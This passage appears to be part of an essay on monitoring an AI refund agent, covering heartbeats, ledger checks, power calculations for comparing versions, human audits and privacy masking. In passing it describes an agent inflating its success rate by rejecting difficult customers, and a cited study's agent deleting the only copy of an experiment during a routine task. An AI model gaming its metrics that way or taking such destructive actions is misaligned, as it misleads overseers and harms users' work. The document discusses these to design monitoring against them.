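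**Liveness should be used only as a failure alarm.** Otherwise, uptime can make a failing agent look healthy. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can finish a run normally and still give a wrong answer. Operators should therefore act on a missing heartbeat but not treat a normal one as evidence that the agent is performing well.

The same caution applies to combined scores. Suppose the retailer's dashboard averages four percentages: uptime, tickets closed, refunds reported and refunds correct. Version A scores 91.5 and version B scores 93.0, even though B refunds fewer customers correctly.

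### A monitoring plan for the refund agent

The retailer could meet these requirements with five kinds of monitoring:

| Measure | Cases | Timing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Every process | Every few seconds | Restart a dead process and alert an engineer |
| Ticket counts and completion reports | All requests | Same day | Find sudden changes to investigate |
| Ledger check | All requests | After seven days | Choose between versions |
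| Safety scan of logs and payments | All runs | Same day | Stop the agent if it leaks data or pays twice |
| Human audit | 300 random requests | Weekly | Find what the ledger and the scan can't show |

A team might hope to do without the automated ledger check by having staff look up the 300 audited refunds. That would be enough to notice a collapse, but not the difference between the two versions. For a true rate p and a sample of n requests, the 95% margin of error is about

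1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p near 0.8 and n = 300, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points. An audit of version B could easily give 81% or more even though its true rate is 79%. If the retailer audited 300 requests from each version, it would have only about a 9% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the retailer needs this many requests from each version:

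n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

Collecting the 12,600 cases would take 21 weeks at 300 a week for each version. Checking them by hand would take 2,100 hours if each lookup took ten minutes, but a program can check them all overnight once the payments have settled.

If the retailer randomly assigns half of its requests to each version, it will receive enough requests in about nine days. The last payments take another seven days, so the result arrives after about 16. An unequal split takes longer. With 10% of requests on version B, the retailer needs about three and a half weeks of requests, and with 1% it needs 33 weeks. A release to 1% of customers is useful for catching disasters, but the retailer must raise the share to detect a two-point loss.

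The retailer should keep version B only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions excludes a loss of two points or more. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, because a small comparison will often miss a real one. With 6,300 requests per version, B would pass about 2.5% of the time if it were truly two points worse than A, and about 80% of the time if it were exactly as good. If B failed narrowly, the retailer could extend the test.

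Sixteen days is a long time for a team that releases every week, but half of the customers have the new version during the test, and the retailer can stop early if banks begin rejecting more payments. Weekly releases are still possible, because one week's requests, split equally between the two versions, are enough to detect a fall of about 2.2 points with the same 80% power.

Weekly releases can also let small losses add up. Ten successive versions could each lose half a point and still pass their own comparisons, for a total loss of five points. The retailer can detect this by keeping a random tenth of requests on an old version for several months, if that version still works safely with the current payment system.

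### What the human auditors should look for

With the ledger check automated, the auditors can spend their time on questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent followed the refund policy, told the customer the truth and respected the customer's wishes. A sample of 300 cases is often enough for this. If 5% of conversations contain a false statement about the policy, the auditors can estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If they find no case of some fault, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about 1% of that week's requests.

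The sample should include requests that the agent rejected. The ledger check counts only valid requests, so an agent that decides which ones are valid can raise its apparent success rate by rejecting difficult customers. Auditors should also trace a few payments by hand, because a bug in the matching program would affect every comparison it makes.

The ledger check intrudes on customers' privacy much less than human audits do. The ledger program needs only a request number, an amount, a coded account identifier and a payment status, so no employee has to read the customer's messages. Auditors do have to read them, but only for 300 requests, or 3% of the week's total. Gupta and colleagues describe suitable safeguards at Nubank, which removes or masks names and other direct identifiers, redacts sensitive financial details, and limits who can see the conversations and for how long. Masking could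 hide a leak of card details from the auditors, so the automated safety scan has to run on the original logs before masking.

### When cheap metrics are enough

Only some agents justify this much work. Suppose each failed refund costs the retailer $8 in staff time. Version B's 200 extra failures then cost $1,600 a week, besides annoying customers, and an automated check will soon pay for itself. Now suppose a new version of an agent that summarizes internal meetings produces 200 more poor summaries a week. If readers notice each one and correct it in ten seconds, they lose about 33 minutes in total. Usage figures and occasional complaints are probably enough to monitor that agent.

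The argument for metrics that are easy to collect therefore depends on users noticing errors quickly and being able to correct them with little effort. If a meeting summary leaves out a decision, a reader who missed the meeting won't know that anything is missing. A small random audit, repeated when the agent changes, can show whether users notice the errors.

The stakes also depend on what the agent can do, not only on its assigned task. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' study deleted the only copy of an experiment during the seemingly harmless task of building a software project. The retailer can leave out most of the safety measures if the summary agent can write only to its own drafts folder. The agent needs them if it can also send emails or delete files, even though its usual work is trivial.
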